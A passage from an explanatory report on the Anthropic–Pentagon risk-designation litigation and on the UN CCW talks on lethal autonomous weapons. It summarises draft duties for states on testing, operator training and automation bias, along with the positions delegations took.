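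The case is still open. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full appeals court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* judged a rehearing likely, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. Soldiers were still using Claude through Maven in May, but Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities".

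### Duties in the UN talks

International rules could settle some of these duties instead of leaving them to each contract. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty.

The draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) of the GGE on LAWS gives most of the safety work to states. States should test these weapons, including through realistic simulations, and train operators and those in the chain of command. They should provide understandable interfaces and prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible. They should also review the legality of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. States and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

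The draft does not rank training against design or testing, set a minimum standard for any of them, or give developers duties of their own. It covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It would therefore not cover the airfield's system as long as the operator has to confirm each launch, even if she confirms every label within a second.

Stop Killer Robots doubts that simulations can reliably test complex systems, and thinks they give useful indications only for simpler, deterministic ones. A later draft, from July 2026, calls for tests in realistic and variable environments. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports this call in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and says such tests are essential for meaningful human control.

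The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, after further changes. According to the automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations), Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

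Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's review conference gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a binding duty to train operators or test weapons.
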